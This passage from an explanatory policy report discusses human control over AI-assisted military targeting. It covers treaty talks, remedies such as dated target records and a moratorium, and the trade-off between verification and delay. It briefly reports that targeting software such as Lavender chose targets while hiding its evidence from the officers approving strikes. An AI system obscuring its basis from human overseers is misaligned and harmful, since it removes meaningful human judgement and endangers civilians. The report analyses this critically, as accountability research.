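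In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter version, which requires the whole system, including its human parts, to respond to the relevant facts in its environment. The chain of command behind the Minab strike would fail this test, because it did not respond to a school that had been visible for years. Many older chains of command with no AI in them would fail it too. The definition therefore identifies the problem well but is demanding as a legal rule.

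Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. The Dutch chair's draft of May 2025 used the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. A program that only recommends targets to a person falls outside this description. The talks were due to conclude at the treaty's review conference in November 2026, and later drafts may have changed the wording.

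Decision-support systems are discussed in a separate process. Following a General Assembly resolution, the UN held informal exchanges on military AI in general in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch used them to call for limits on AI in targeting, but the exchanges were not treaty negotiations. An approving officer may therefore have less protection from a misleading recommendation than from a malfunctioning weapon, although Article 57 applies to both.

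### Remedies and the losses they address

Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. States could lift it once they had guaranteed, among other things, reliable data, traceable systems and informed human decisions made at a speed people can handle. The table compares this proposal with four narrower ones.

| Proposal | Loss it addresses | Where it might have helped | Main weakness |
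|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory vetting | A fact recorded outside the target database | Minab | The agency may consult only the same database |
| Dated and sourced target records | Age or doubt missing from a summary | Minab | Someone has to act on the date |
| An independent second source | A fact that nobody has recorded | The F/A-18 in 2003 | Two reports may share one faulty origin |
| A duty to pass on doubts | A caveat that a relay softens or drops | Uruzgan and Kunduz | More false alarms |
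| A moratorium on AI in targeting | Evidence hidden behind a score or recommendation | Gaza's target lists | Human relays and old databases remain |

Dated records are the easiest of these measures to introduce and should come first. The date has to be that of the last observation, not the last review. Each record should also link to the original source so that readers can check anything they doubt.

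Vetting is then easier to ration. If each target takes two hours, 20 analysts would need about 12 working days to vet 1,000 targets. If only 200 of those are fixed sites that nobody has observed for a year, the analysts could vet those in two and a half days. The rule should also specify which databases the agency must search.

A duty to pass on doubts should also specify where to record them. The analyst in 2019 wrote something down, so a general instruction to report concerns might have changed nothing. A compulsory field in the target record that only a named person could clear, and only by giving a reason, would be better. This would also help when a commander disbelieves a warning, because the commander would have to explain the decision in writing.

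A moratorium would help most where software chooses the target and hides the evidence, as Lavender reportedly did. By slowing the staff down, it might have reduced the number of targets on the first day in Iran, and so the chance of hitting the school. But it would not have corrected the record, and it could stop armed forces from using software to find outdated entries. A narrower ban on recommendations that do not show their evidence would still allow that use.

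### The case against delay

Every additional check takes time, and delay can also kill people. An enemy may launch a missile while staff wait for an answer, and troops under attack may die before an aircraft can help them. Requiring Air Force controllers to approve each Patriot engagement carried this risk. The Pentagon's April doctrine, as Bloomberg News quotes it, suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

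Defense Secretary Hegseth has made a similar argument about counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, in a September 2026 memo, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and required anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation. The memo concerns approvals for equipment, not individual attacks, but the principle is sound. If it applied to targeting, an officer would have to justify waiting, and for the same reason should have to justify attacking despite a recorded doubt.

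Two invented cases show when waiting for a check is worthwhile. In the first, a suspected launcher has a 10% chance of firing during a one-hour check and would kill five people, so waiting adds 0.5 expected deaths. If there is a 1% chance that it is really a civilian lorry with two people inside, even a perfect check would save only 0.02 expected deaths. In the second, a building has a 1% chance of being a school with 100 people inside. A check that finds 60% of such errors would save 0.6 expected deaths, and waiting an hour may do almost no harm because the building cannot move.

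The military value of some buildings depends on timing. A headquarters may be empty an hour later, and an opening attack loses much of its effect if the enemy has warning. This is a reason to verify fixed targets before a war, when checking delays no attack, and to check again if the observation is old by the time the order comes.
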